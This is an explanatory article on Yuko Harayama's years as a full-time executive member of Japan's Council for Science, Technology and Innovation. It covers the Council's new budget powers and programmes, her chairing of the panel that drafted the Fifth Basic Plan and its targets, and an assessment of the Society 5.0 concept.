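# Yuko Harayama on Japan's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, 2013–2018

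## Who is Yuko Harayama, and what could an executive member of the Council do?

Yuko Harayama (born 1951) is a Japanese economist who studies how universities and public research contribute to economic growth. From March 2013 to 2018 she was a full-time executive member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Cabinet Office body where the prime minister, six ministers and eight members from outside the cabinet set the direction of national science policy. During those years the Council wrote the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which introduced the phrase "Society 5.0", and Harayama chaired the Cabinet Office's first advisory board on artificial intelligence and society.

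Executive members are the eight Council members who are not ministers. They have no ministry to run, so how much the post matters depends largely on what the Council can do as a body. The Council's powers grew quickly in Harayama's first fourteen months.

### The road to the appointment

Harayama left Japan for France at 14, took a degree in mathematics at Besançon in 1973, and then stopped studying to raise three children. She returned to university in Geneva, where her husband had found a post. In *Lab management and a career straddling the field and national borders*, an oral history recorded in 2023 by RIKEN, Japan's largest research organisation, she recalled starting with education and moving into economics because she wanted to know the economic value of a higher education system. She finished a doctorate in education in 1996 and another in economics in 1997. Her economic research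 examined why government has to pay for research and how public money for science leads to growth. A council that debates the science budget every year faces much the same questions.

Between the two doctorates she spent a year at Stanford, going through archives and interviewing the people who had connected the university with Silicon Valley companies. Her host there, the economist Masahiko Aoki, later headed a research institute under Japan's economy ministry and hired her as a fellow in 2001. A year later she moved to Tohoku University in Sendai, where the engineering school was setting up a department to teach engineers how inventions become products. The school wanted about half the department's professors to come from outside engineering.

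Harayama's research topic led her into government work. By the mid-2000s the Japanese government wanted to promote innovation actively, and in 2006 she joined the Council, then called the Council for Science and Technology Policy, for two years. She told RIKEN that this was a side job alongside a full-time professorship. In September 2010 she took a two-year sabbatical from Tohoku and went to Paris as deputy director of the science, technology and industry directorate at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies.

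Harayama held the OECD post before her 2013 term on the Council. WIPO's *Dr. Yuko Harayama*, a 2014 biography, places her two years in Paris "prior to joining" the Council, and Gender Summit's *Dr. Yuko Harayama* describes her as "rejoining" it in 2013, which fits her earlier part-time spell there.

Economists at the time commonly used the concept of a "national innovation system" to describe how companies, universities and government agencies interact, and how the institutions governing their dealings make new products more or less likely. In an interview for Hitachi's *Japan's Science and Technology Policies for Addressing Global Social Challenges*, Harayama said that while working on the OECD's Innovation Strategy in Paris, she had proposed at a brainstorming meeting to extend this concept to an "ecosystem". She reasoned that a company and a university following an agreed research plan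 are only doing conventional joint research. In her view, innovation turns up in unexpected places, often because people from different fields happen to meet, so policy should also encourage looser relationships without contracts. She called the stock of such relationships social capital. Her account of the meeting is the only one used here, and she did not say in the interview how the OECD responded.

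Prime Minister Shinzo Abe appointed Harayama to the Council in March 2013. The best estimate is that her term ended in early 2018, probably around March. *RIKEN appoints Dr. Yuko Harayama new Executive Director* (2020), from the Swiss government's Science & Technology Office Tokyo, gives the years as 2013 to 2018. *Yuko Harayama*, a profile by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, counts five years at the Cabinet Office, which would end around the start of March 2018 if counted from March 2013, though "five years" may be a round number. Two rosters of the Council's evaluation panel are consistent with this estimate. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議 評価専門調査会 委員名簿* (2016) lists her among the Council members in November 2016. The Cabinet Office's *総合科学技術・ｲﾉﾍﾞｰｼｮﾝ会議 評価専門調査会委員名簿* (2018), dated 21 June 2018, does not list her, though a member can leave the panel without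 leaving the Council.

### Who sits on the Council and how it meets

The government created the Council in January 2001 and placed it in the Cabinet Office, above the ministries. That year's plan called it a "control tower" for science policy. Ministries kept running their own research programmes, and the Council was to give them common priorities, principles for dividing resources and guidelines for evaluating projects.

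The prime minister chairs the Council. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *総合科学技術会議議員名簿* lists the members in Harayama's first months. The roster is undated but must fall between March 2013 and May 2014, since it includes her and uses the Council's old name. It lists Abe, the chief cabinet secretary, the ministers for science policy, internal affairs, finance, education and the economy, and eight executive members. The executive members included the president of Osaka University, professors from Tokyo and Hitotsubashi, and the vice chairmen of Toyota and Sony. Only two of the eight, Kazuo Kyuma and Harayama, were full-time.

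Six of the eight members also had a university, a company or another institution to look after, so much of the Council's work between meetings probably fell to the two full-time members.

Harayama explained how executive members are chosen in Physics World's *Innovation in Japan*, an interview from her time in office. Seven of the eight are political appointees who, she said, "receive a call one day". The eighth seat belongs to the president of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers. The government also tries to balance academia with business and women with men, though no law requires the gender balance. From the beginning, two of the eight had usually been women, which she thought "not so bad in a Japanese context".

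The full Council meets when the prime minister's schedule allows. Members ask the prime minister's office for a meeting when they need one, and on average they get one every two months. The regular work happens in weekly Thursday meetings, which Harayama described in slides for a committee of the Science Council after she had left office. In these, the executive members meet with the science minister and the minister's political deputies. Some sessions are open to the public, and others are closed or informal. The executive members can also publish their own papers, which lets them set out a position before the full Council has one.

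The Council also fills the role that a chief science adviser has in some countries. Harayama told Physics World that after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the government concluded that it had relied too much on committees of specialists from one field, such as nuclear power, and needed advice from a wider range of people. It chose not to appoint a chief science adviser and left that role to the Council.

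### The powers gained in 2013 and 2014

Abe's new government wanted a growth strategy in 2013 and told the Council to write the science part. That June, the Council produced the first Comprehensive Strategy, a yearly document that turns the broad directions of the five-year Basic Plan into actions. One of its three pillars was strengthening the Council itself. Harayama and the economist René Carraz recount what followed in *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*.

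The first change concerned the budget. Japanese ministries draw up budget requests before the finance ministry decides what they will get. Starting with the requests for fiscal 2014, the Council was to set priorities and coordinate science spending across ministries while they were preparing these requests, through a new budget strategy conference. Harayama's slides describe this as the Council taking the lead in the science budget. The point of the reform was to act early, because overlapping projects are easier to merge or drop before the requests go in than after each ministry has begun defending its own. But the Council did not gain the power to grant money from the ministries' budgets.

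The act that established the Cabinet Office did not let the Council design and run its own programmes, so the law had to change. Parliament passed the amendments in May 2014, widening the Council's remit and adding "Innovation" to its name. Harayama told Physics World that the new word meant innovation driven by science and technology, rather than purely entrepreneurial business models.

The Council created two programmes:

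- The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) paid for work that cut across the boundaries of ministries. In the 2014 Comprehensive Strategy the Council regrouped its roadmaps for Japan's large problems around it. The previous year's list of such problems had clean and affordable energy, healthy old age, the next generation of infrastructure, the revival of the regions and recovery from the 2011 earthquake.
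- Impulsing Paradigm Change through Disruptive Technologies (ImPACT) paid for research with a high risk of failure and, if it worked, drastic effects on industry or society.

SIP and ImPACT addressed different weaknesses. A ministry has little reason to pay for a project that mostly benefits another ministry's field, so SIP gave such projects a sponsor. ImPACT was for ideas that a cautious funder would turn down. Carraz and Harayama present the two programmes as the Council's tools for policy experiments. They also report that the 2014 strategy called for more "interactions", through new kinds of innovation hubs and easier movement of people between institutions. This is close to the ecosystem that Harayama had argued for in Paris, but the resemblance doesn't show that she put it in the strategy, because plenty of people in innovation policy held similar views by then.

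Harayama told Physics World that before Abe became prime minister, the Council had no budget that it could allocate to projects. The members proposed one, and "after a long negotiation, we finally succeeded". She didn't say who had resisted or what the Council gave up to get it, and neither the interview nor her later slides give a figure for SIP or ImPACT. Her account should be read with caution because she was a member describing her own institution's success. But the law did change and the programmes did start, so the core of her account doesn't rest on her word alone.

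She also described a shift in who sets the agenda. In the past, the prime minister would ask for a report when a large question came up. By the time of the interview, the Council could propose topics and policies to him. This may have been the more useful gain for an executive member, since an adviser who can only answer questions can't raise an issue the prime minister hasn't asked about.

### What a member could and could not decide

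Harayama spoke most plainly about the limit set by the budget. Asked why Japan's spending on science was falling, she said it was "staying at the same level". The Council tried to raise it each year but in recent years had mostly failed, because science competed with other priorities, above all social security. An ageing population pushes up the cost of pensions and health care, and Japan's public debt was already large and growing. By her figures, Japan spent almost 4% of its gross domestic product on science and technology, a high share by international standards, but public spending came to less than 1% of GDP. The Council wanted at least 1% from the state and more than 4% in total, which she called "the negotiating position".

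Planned public investment had levelled off before Harayama's term. Carraz and Harayama give it as ¥17 trillion for the First Basic Plan (1996–2000), ¥24 trillion for the Second and ¥25 trillion for the Third, so nearly all of the growth came in one step around the turn of the century. The prime minister chaired the Council throughout her term and the finance minister had a seat on it, but this was not enough to change the total much. In 2013 the Council had gained influence over how the money was divided, plus a portion of its own to spend.

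Within these bounds, a single full-time member could have considerable influence. Harayama could raise a subject on a Thursday, help to write a paper with the other executive members, and lead the groups that prepared the Council's decisions. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *科学技術イノベーション政策推進専門調査会 委員名簿* (2014) lists her as chair of the expert panel on promoting science, technology and innovation policy in October 2014. The panel also included five other Council members, among them the chairman of Hitachi and the president of the Science Council, and eight outside specialists from universities, hospitals and companies. The chair of such a panel has a large say in which questions it takes up and in the draft that reaches the ministers.

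She could not adopt any of it on her own authority. A Basic Plan needed approval from the full Council and then the cabinet. The annual budget went through the finance ministry and parliament, and the ministries kept their own programmes and staff. Writing after the reforms, Carraz and Harayama still described Japanese innovation policy as the product of a centralised culture with large companies and ministries at its centre. They wrote that new actors had supplemented the influence of these companies and ministries since the 1990s but had not replaced it.

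## What part did Harayama play in writing the Fifth Basic Plan?

Harayama chaired the expert panel that prepared the Fifth Basic Plan, and she was one of the eight executive members who wrote the paper the panel started from. But Cabinet Office staff wrote the drafts, and all eight members took part throughout. Her influence is easier to see in the choice of questions and the approach than in particular sentences.

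### From the request to the cabinet decision

The Fourth Basic Plan ran until March 2016. Harayama's slides for the Science Council date a follow-up review of it to October 2014. On the 22nd of that month, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe asked the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which he also chaired, for advice on the next plan. The only reason given in the request, published by the Cabinet Office of Japan, is that the Council needs to deliberate on a plan for the five years from fiscal 2016. On paper, at least, the Council was free to advise as it chose.

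On the same day, the Council set up a panel on the Basic Plan and gave it about eighteen months, according to the founding decision released by the Cabinet Office of Japan. The eight executive members also issued a joint paper, which the Cabinet Office later gave to the panel. Their names are listed in Japanese alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who led the writing.

The members wrote that science and innovation had entered an "era of great change". Computing and networks were creating value across national borders and between industries. Research no longer had to pass in sequence from basic science to application to product, because a result at any stage might go straight into use. They expected this to move faster than people imagined and perhaps in ways nobody could forecast. They proposed eight subjects for the plan:

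- researchers' careers and mobility
- reform of universities and research institutes
- research funding
- cooperation between institutions, and innovation in the regions
- research that the state should lead
- international strategy
- communication with the public
- a target for public investment

The panel first met on 4 December 2014. *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議基本計画専門調査会における第5期科学技術基本計画の検討状況について*, a progress report from the economy ministry (METI), lists nine meetings up to 14 May 2015. The panel spent the early meetings on past policy, basic research, careers, funding and links with industry. It spent the last three on an interim report, which it issued on 28 May.

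The executive members wrote a second paper, on how to make the plan more concrete. Harayama dates it to 10 April 2015, the day after the panel's fifth meeting and about two weeks before the panel saw a draft of the interim report. The paper probably contributed to that draft.

In June the Council issued that year's Comprehensive Strategy, and the panel resumed in July. After a public consultation, the Council approved its report on 18 December 2015. The cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016, fifteen months after Abe's request. The Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016) bears that date. The plan took effect on 1 April.

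### What Harayama did as chair

The roster in METI's progress report lists Harayama as chair of the Basic Plan panel, which was larger than the innovation policy panel she already chaired. The Basic Plan panel also included the other seven executive members and eighteen outside specialists. Four of the specialists also served on the innovation policy panel. The rest included a television news commentator, an adviser to the machinery maker Komatsu and a consultant on work-life balance.

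The executive members set out the direction in October 2014, worked on the details in the panel that Harayama ran, and then sat on the Council that approved the result.

The Cabinet Office's published minutes of the seventh meeting, on 23 April 2015, show how she did this. The first item was science and society, which Harayama told the panel was less worked out than the other parts. She asked for concrete proposals, then answered almost every speaker, usually by asking what the government could do about the point they had raised.

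Takahiro Ueyama, a professor at Keio University, brought up research on the ethical, legal and social implications of technology (ELSI). He said American funders had set aside 3% and later 5% of their budgets for it around the time of the human genome project. Harayama agreed that such research in Japan had not reached critical mass, but she doubted that a compulsory percentage would help. In her view, researchers would probably meet the requirement without changing how they thought, and having ethics specialists could let other researchers treat the subject as someone else's job. She wanted both specialists and wider awareness among researchers, and asked the panel for ideas on how to achieve this.

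She also disagreed, politely, about robots and jobs. Tatsuhiko Saruwatari, a vice president of the bathroom manufacturer Toto, said his company had moved workers displaced by robots to its customer advice service. Costs rose at first, but happier customers made up for it, and he concluded that robots need not cause an employment problem if people moved to work that only people can do. Harayama replied that the transition was the hardest part. She said workers would need a way to learn other skills or change direction, and the government had to plan for this alongside the technology.

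She said that ordinary citizens should take part in public debate as well as the interested parties, and that people with negative views needed a way to be heard. She expected no uniform solution and favoured trying several approaches and learning from the results.

Harayama closed the item by saying the subject needed more work before the final plan. The panel returned to it on 16 July, when the agenda published by the Cabinet Office included an interim report from a study group on innovation and society. The finished plan has a chapter on the subject. She was not solely responsible for that chapter, since other members had also pressed for it and every earlier Basic Plan had touched on the subject. But she kept it under discussion when the panel was short of time and the draft said little about it.

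### Preparing for a future nobody can predict

Carraz and Harayama describe the preparation of the plan as a new method. The executive members began with brainstorming sessions to agree on guiding principles. These sessions produced the principle of "preparedness", the idea that since nobody could foresee the next few years, the plan should make Japan better able to respond to whatever happened. In parallel, the Council formally assessed twenty years of Basic Plans and compared Japan's policies with those of other countries.

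The argument for this is partly historical. From 1975 to 1985 the government and the big electronics companies ran a ¥130 billion project to catch up in semiconductors, with the state paying 22%, and Japan became a world leader. In the 1980s the government tried again with the Fifth Generation Computer Project, which was meant to produce a new kind of computer and break IBM's dominance, but advances in microprocessors made its goals obsolete before it ended. Carraz and Harayama conclude that a government can direct research well while a country is catching up, because it can see what the leaders have built, but that at the frontier it has no such guide and backing a single technology can easily go wrong.

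If so, public money should go to what will be useful in many possible futures, such as capable people, basic research and room to test ideas. The executive members' first paper already contained much of this. They asked for an environment that accepts people who try new things without fear of failure, and a society that learns from the failures.

The Council turned this approach into four pillars, which CSTI's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015) sets out as follows:

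1. Creating new value for future industry and social change. This covers high-risk research and the "super smart society".
2. Addressing economic and social challenges, such as energy supply, ageing and natural disasters.
3. Reinforcing the "fundamentals": researchers, basic research and the funding that supports them.
4. Building a system in which people, knowledge and money move easily between universities, companies and public institutes.

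The pillars developed gradually. At the panel's second meeting, in January 2015, the staff sorted state-supported research into work on future industries, work on social problems, and excellent basic research, which correspond closely to the first three pillars. The interim report had three pillars plus a "virtuous circle" of people, knowledge and money, an arrangement Harayama's slides abbreviate to "3+1". A later outline made the circle a fourth pillar, according to a Cabinet Office comparison.

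The Second and Third Basic Plans gave priority to four fields: life sciences, information technology, the environment, and nanotechnology and materials. The Fourth, written around the time of the 2011 earthquake, started from problems and concentrated on reconstruction, green innovation and innovation in health. The Fifth kept the problems as its second pillar but no longer organised everything around them.

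One reason appears in the questions the staff put to the panel at its first meeting. They asked how a problem-solving plan should treat discoveries that don't answer any problem on the list, how large or small the problems should be, and whether anyone could set useful indicators for them. Assessing the Fourth Plan, the Council said that the shift from science policy to innovation policy "may not be progressing sufficiently". It also warned that Japan was slipping in international rankings for both the number and quality of its research papers.

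The plan emphasised preparedness but still listed priority technologies. Carraz and Harayama name several fields that it favoured, including robotics, cybersecurity and the analysis of large data sets. CSTI also carried over eleven priority "systems" from the 2015 Comprehensive Strategy, including intelligent transport and energy networks. Ministries have to decide how to spend their research money, so a plan without any priorities would have been of little use to them. The change was one of emphasis, and Carraz and Harayama somewhat overstate it when they contrast the plan with the technology-driven ones before it. They do admit that making space for ideas from below proved "a big challenge" in formulating the plan.

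*The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary* (Harayama and Takegami, 2016) gave much the same account to specialists in public planning a few months after the plan began. It described preparedness and a forward-looking approach as key to the plan's shape, and said that working with government, universities, industry and citizens had become imperative "from conception to implementation". There is modest evidence of such collaboration at the conception stage, where the panel had a fairly broad membership and a public consultation took place late in the process.

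### The money and the eight targets

The executive members had asked for a spending target in October 2014, and the plan set one for public investment in research of 1% of GDP, or about ¥26 trillion over five years. This was only 4% more than the ¥25 trillion planned for the Third Basic Plan ten years earlier. CSTI acknowledged that the government had missed its research spending targets since the Second Plan, so there was reason to doubt that it would meet this one.

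The plan also set eight numerical targets, which Harayama lists:

1. Increase the number of full-time university teachers under 40 by 10%, and eventually raise their share to at least 30%.
2. Make women 30% of newly hired researchers in the natural sciences as a whole. The targets by field were 20% in science, 15% in engineering, 30% in agriculture, and 30% in medicine, dentistry and pharmacy combined.
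3. Publish more papers, with 10% of them among the most cited tenth.
4. Increase the number of researchers moving between sectors, such as from universities to companies, by 20%.
5. Increase the money that universities and national research institutes receive from companies for joint research by 50%.
6. Double the number of research-based start-ups that list on a stock exchange.
7. Raise the share of small and medium-sized companies in domestic patent applications to 15%.
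8. Increase the number of licensing contracts for university patents by 50%.

The third target is less ambitious than it looks. By definition, a tenth of the world's papers are among the most cited tenth, so Japan only had to reach the world average to meet it. The targets for women are inconsistent. If every field exactly met its own target, the total would fall short of 30%, because no field's target is higher than that and two are lower.

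The targets also fit poorly with the plan's main idea, because Japan could have met all eight without coming any closer to a super smart society. Harayama's slides group the indicators by pillar, and in that grouping the first three targets belong to fundamentals and most of the others to the movement of people, knowledge and money. Only the target for start-up listings falls under future industry and social change, and no target measures progress on a social problem.

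Nine years before her full-time term, Harayama (2004) observed in *Prospects of the Third Phase of the Science and Technology Basic Plan* that the First Plan had pursued quantitative goals with mixed success. Still, in October 2014 she signed a paper calling for indicators wherever possible and a check on progress every year.

In her slides, Harayama explains that indicators help a government see where it stands, state its goals clearly and check whether its policies fit them. She also briefly notes concerns about the level of detail, goals versus process, quantity versus quality, spillovers and unexpected results, and cost. The concern about unexpected results matters most for this plan, because a government that expects surprises can't know in advance what to count, and a project may be most valuable for something that no indicator covers.

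The Council put a similar warning in its report. It told the government not to let meeting the numbers become the goal, and said the targets described the country as a whole and were not meant for judging individual institutions or researchers. A university that needs money may have trouble separating the national targets from judgments of its own performance.

Harayama's slides give no results for the eight targets. She made the slides after leaving the Council, while the plan was still running, so they don't show which targets Japan had met by March 2021.

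### Who came up with Society 5.0?

Some press descriptions call Harayama an initiator of Society 5.0, but she tends to say "we" when she talks about its origin, and Carraz and Harayama credit the term to the Council.

The papers show roughly when the idea arrived. The executive members' paper of October 2014 discusses data-driven innovation and mentions the Internet of Things, the connection of everyday objects to networks, but it uses neither "Society 5.0" nor "super smart society". In January 2015 the staff gave the panel a handout about a "digital society". On 23 April Kotaro Tanaka, a Cabinet Office official, presented the draft interim report, which included the "super smart society" and the idea of supplying what people need, when they need it and in the right amount.

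The phrase "super smart society" appears in a heading of the interim report published by the Cabinet Office of Japan and has its own section in the later outline. Neither heading includes "Society 5.0". That name appears beside "super smart society" in the Council's report of December 2015, with a footnote explaining the number. So the description came first, and the name was probably added in the second half of 2015.

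None of these papers records who proposed either phrase. Harayama is a plausible candidate because she took part in the brainstorming and chaired the panel while the idea was developing. Others with an interest in the idea also took part, including Hiroaki Nakanishi, who ran Hitachi, and Takeshi Uchiyamada, a senior figure at Toyota. Both companies later built Society 5.0 into their strategies. Tanaka and his colleagues, who prepared the drafts, could also have come up with the wording.

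"Initiator" is a fair description of Harayama if it means that she led the process from which Society 5.0 emerged. There is no good evidence that she invented the idea alone, and her own use of "we" fits the record better. The abstract of her 2016 article with Takegami focuses on preparedness and doesn't mention Society 5.0.

Her part in promoting the idea is much clearer and may explain why journalists connected it with her. In July 2016, three months after the plan took effect, the Foreign Press Center Japan published slides by Harayama (2016), *GDP600兆円へ 科学技術イノベーション政策が目指すはSociety 5.0!*. The title presents Society 5.0 as the aim of innovation policy on the way to a ¥600 trillion economy. She began with Japan's slow productivity growth and shrinking working-age population, and tied Society 5.0 to the growth strategy that Abe's government had updated the month before.

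## What did Harayama mean by Society 5.0, and does the idea hold up?

Harayama used "Society 5.0" to mean a society that uses digital technology to meet people's needs and lets its members help decide what it should become. The idea holds up fairly well as an argument about where innovation policy should start. It is weaker as a plan, because Harayama and the Council left open who decides when needs conflict and what happens to people who don't want to take part.

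### Two definitions

In the Fifth Basic Plan, "Society 5.0" was first of all CSTI's name for the policy initiatives meant to bring about the "super smart society". CSTI described this society as one that supplies the right goods and services, in the right amount, to whoever needs them, when they need them. Everyone would receive high-quality services and live comfortably, whatever their age, sex, region or language.

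The government now uses a different definition. The Cabinet Office's undated web page *Society 5.0* describes a "human-centered society" that reconciles economic development with solving social problems by closely integrating cyberspace and physical space. Both that page and *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), from the education and science ministry (MEXT), credit this wording to the Fifth Basic Plan, but the defining sentence doesn't appear in the chapter where the Council introduced the idea. Officials were using similar wording by September 2019, when MEXT (2019) described Society 5.0 as human-centred in a text on research programmes.

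The change makes progress harder to judge. Under the plan's definition, one could ask people in a mountain village whether they can see a doctor when they need to. The later definition adds economic growth and drops the differences of age, sex, region and language. It also assumes that growth and social aims are compatible, which a policy would have to show. But it is closer to Harayama's own emphasis. In the plan's wording, people mostly receive services, although the Council also wanted anyone to be able to provide them. By July 2016, Harayama's slides already included the phrase "people as the core".

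Both definitions depend on the same technical process. Sensors and records capture what happens in the physical world, computers store and analyse the data, and the results guide a vehicle, a machine or a person. CSTI thought it unrealistic to connect everything at once, so ministries, companies and universities would first improve the plan's eleven priority systems one by one, with transport, energy and manufacturing at the core. They would then link the systems through a shared platform with common data formats and security technology.

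### Harayama's argument

Harayama began with a long view of history. In the slides for the foreign press, Harayama (2016), in *600 Trillion Yen GDP Target STI Policies for Moving Toward Society 5.0!*, matched each earlier kind of society with a value worth keeping:

| Society | What Harayama associated with it | Value to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Living in symbiosis with nature | Sustainability |
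| Agricultural | Organisation, leading to nation states | Inclusiveness |
| Industrial | Mastery of power, leading to mass production | Efficiency |
| Information | Networks and intangible assets, leading to added value | Power of intellect |

Society 5.0 was meant to combine all four values. This is weak as history. Farming societies organised people into states, but many relied on serfdom or slavery, and the slides include no explanation of why the lesson should be inclusiveness. The first four stages also describe how people have lived, while the fifth is a goal. Harayama even told Hitachi that Society 5.0 was an information society built on the fourth stage. The scheme works better as a checklist, since an efficient service that leaves out half the village would fail on inclusiveness.

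Digital technology is only a means in this argument. Harayama told Hitachi that technology had traditionally driven social development and that she wanted to reverse the order, asking first what kind of society would make people happy and give them a sense of worth. She made the same point in *Society 5.0*, a Slovenia Times interview from about two years after she left government. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japanese companies had competed by adding functions to their products and keeping costs below those of European rivals. She said that people who already live comfortably care at least as much about social value as about economic value.

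She also wanted many more people to take part in innovation, especially women, the young and the elderly. She told Hitachi that the norm of one earner supporting a family was giving way to one where each member might work towards their own goals, and that people should be able to change how they work at different times of life. She had particular hopes for "game changers", people willing to upset existing practice. She thought Japanese norms held them back, and that they needed room to fail and try again. Although she had just chaired the writing of a government plan, she doubted that a government could create such conditions by decree.

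Harayama responded by deliberately leaving the concept unfinished. She said the "national innovation system" had also started out vague. It came up in OECD policy discussions in the 1990s and took shape over years of debate. She hoped citizens would develop Society 5.0 in a similar way. In slides for a Japanese think tank, Harayama (2021) summed it up as designing the future society together, experimenting and learning.

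### A different case for each audience

In December 2015, shortly before the Council approved the plan, Harayama prepared slides on data and innovation policy for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. *ICT and Innovation Key Challenges for Policy Makers* (Harayama, 2015) refers to an "Ultra-Smart Society" but leaves out the five stages. Her examples were Uber, Airbnb and remote medical diagnosis, and one slide covered how governments can measure what public investment in innovation achieves.

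Seven months later, Harayama spoke to the foreign press about growth and the ¥600 trillion target. In early 2017 she wrote about jobs in *「Society 5.0における人々の労働と所得」を考える* (Harayama, 2017), a foreword to a journal issue on work and income. She argued that Japan had to adapt its social institutions as well as invest in science to get the full benefit of new technologies. Speaking with Hitachi that year, she stressed that companies had a duty to lead, using their staff, money, networks and expertise.

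Speakers naturally emphasize what their audience cares about, and these versions don't directly contradict each other. But a finance official, a trade union and an electronics company could all support Society 5.0 for different reasons. A van that takes five pensioners to a clinic, for example, may do a lot for inclusiveness and very little for GDP. Harayama didn't say in any of these talks and writings which aim should take priority when they conflict.

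### The comparison with Industry 4.0

The name "Society 5.0" refers to a fifth kind of society. It resembles "Industry 4.0", the German programme for connecting machines, products and suppliers through digital networks, but that name refers to a fourth industrial revolution. CSTI grouped Industry 4.0 with the American "Advanced Manufacturing Partnership" and "Made in China 2025" as manufacturing programmes. It wanted Japan to go further, into transport, health care, finance and public services, partly because the country's population was ageing. Carraz and Harayama also contrast the digital transformation of manufacturing with that of society itself.

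Society 5.0 does differ from Industry 4.0, but less than the names suggest. Manufacturing was one of the plan's three core systems, and many of the technologies CSTI chose to strengthen, such as sensors and robotics, would have suited a factory programme just as well. CSTI also hoped to export the finished systems, turning Japan's experience of ageing and natural disasters into a commercial strength. Harayama told The Slovenia Times that foreign colleagues felt comfortable with the idea, particularly a German who was promoting Industry 4.0, but her account of friendly reactions at conferences is weak evidence that the idea works.

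The wider scope also makes data harder to combine than it usually is in a factory. A manufacturer owns its machines and can have them connected, but in a town the bus company, the clinic, the road authority and the residents each hold some of the data, and usually none of them can order the others to share it.

### A test case: a ride to the clinic

Harayama discussed transport for older people more than once. In her January 2017 slides, *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像* (Harayama, 2017), she expected car-sharing and ride-sharing to help the elderly and residents of depopulated areas get around, and driver assistance and self-driving cars to prevent accidents caused by failing judgement. She later told The Slovenia Times that active older people were less likely to develop dementia, and that the best way to keep them active was to keep them mobile.

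Suppose an 82-year-old woman in a mountain village has given up driving and needs to see a doctor. A basic ride service needs data on her location, her destination, when she wants to travel and which vehicles are free. A self-driving vehicle also needs a detailed, current map of the road. Harayama's ITU slides list location data, infrastructure data and a "dynamic map" for transport, and CSTI planned to make satellite positioning and weather data available through the shared platform. Little of this data is private, apart from the record of the woman's trips.

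But CSTI also wanted the super smart society to anticipate needs. The operator would have to see her medical appointments or learn her habits from past journeys to offer her a ride before she asks. CSTI included "human activity data" among the data it wanted to use. A telephone number and a well-run van might provide most of the benefit. Predicting when she will want to travel would add some convenience but intrude much more on her privacy.

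It is less clear who would make the decisions. CSTI gave industry, universities and ministries the job of building the platform, but kept the job of setting priorities. Its chapter on Society 5.0 doesn't explain who would choose the fares and hours, or who would go first when two people need the only van. Carraz and Harayama expect users and citizens to shape how such systems are used and accepted, which is different from designing them. The question is easier for farming, another of Harayama's examples, because a farmer who receives weather, crop and market data can still decide what to plant.

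The woman's right to decline is also unsettled. Harayama's January 2017 slides list freedom in dealing with AI, the "right to be forgotten" (to have old personal data deleted) and responsibility for accidents only as questions for the Cabinet Office's advisory board to examine. Even a formal right to refuse would do little for her if the new service had replaced the bus. She would need an alternative, such as a driver she could telephone, which CSTI's chapter doesn't require.

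### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that Society 5.0 could mean almost anything. Harayama's comparison with the "national innovation system" only partly answers it. Researchers used that concept to describe existing economies, so they could check it against the facts and correct it. Society 5.0 is a goal, so it needs a definition of success, which the plan's numerical targets didn't provide. The vagueness also makes its cost hard to establish. When The Slovenia Times asked how much the government had invested, Harayama mentioned research programmes that spanned ministries. She cited ¥32.5 billion from a 2017 supplementary budget and ¥28 billion for 2019, both for promoting science and innovation, but gave no total for Society 5.0.

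Critics could also say that officials picked the technologies first and looked for uses afterwards. Harayama argued that policymakers should picture the future society first and then choose the technologies it needs. The plan only partly follows that approach. CSTI said the name referred to a society created by changes led by science and technology, and it devoted several pages of the plan to priority technologies. Harayama's own foreword on work and income calls for adapting institutions to technology, which is the order she had wanted to reverse.

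She seems to have seen the danger. In her January 2017 slides, she called for "policy innovation" and ended by asking whether government-led innovation had limits and who the main actors should be. Four years later, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* listed "digitalization for digitalization's sake" among the problems of past policy and criticized digital projects for concentrating on making existing work more efficient. This criticism was about Japanese policy in general, but it is what one would expect if technology had come first.

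The replies on surveillance are weaker. CSTI warned that cyberattacks would do more damage once digital and physical systems merged. It wanted security built in from the design stage and promised research on protecting personal information. Harayama told The Slovenia Times that security was a never-ending contest in which individuals had to be careful too. Most of this concerns attackers. The platform is meant to combine data from different systems, but the replies set no clear limit on what a legitimate operator, or the state, may learn by combining records of a person's travel, health and purchases.

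Harayama argued strongly for public participation but described few ways to bring it about. Her 2021 slides quote the American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who argued in 1972 that science can't answer some questions that can be stated in scientific terms. When work on such questions affects the public, Weinberg wrote, "we have no choice but to welcome public participation". Yet her 2016 slides list "fostering social acceptance" among the tasks of that year's Comprehensive Strategy, and fostering acceptance means deciding beforehand what people should accept. The same phrase appears alongside a step for installing sensors in cities in *Revitalizing Japan by Realizing Society 5.0*, a 2017 roadmap from Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

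Harayama said that Society 5.0 depended more on acceptance by society than on the government. Such acceptance would let citizens reject a finished service without giving them a say in its design. Carraz and Harayama concede that greater digitisation could bring "dystopian technological changes" and unintended harm. They expect everyone involved in innovation to take social responsibility, but they don't propose a body or procedure to enforce this.

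### The Sixth and Seventh Basic Plans

The Sixth Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in March 2021, kept Society 5.0 as its central vision but redefined it. According to the Cabinet Office, it now meant a sustainable and resilient society that keeps people safe and lets each person achieve their own kind of well-being. The Covid-19 pandemic had just disrupted supply chains and moved much work and teaching online, which helps to explain the attention to resilience. The government also wanted a "digital twin" of every element of society, a computer model in which planners can test changes before making them in the real world.

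The Sixth Plan kept the name "Society 5.0" but relied partly on "backcasting", which means choosing a future and working backwards to the steps that lead there. In her slides that September, Harayama pointed to the limits of both planning and backcasting and called for the ability to experiment, learn and change course.

The name was still in official use in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0の実現に向けた科学技術・イノベーション政策*, an annex to that year's innovation strategy, presented science policy as a way of realising Society 5.0. The electronics industry association JEITA also used the name in *産業競争力強化と Society 5.0 の実現に向けて* (2025), where it asked for a strategy to win Japanese companies a central place in Society 5.0.

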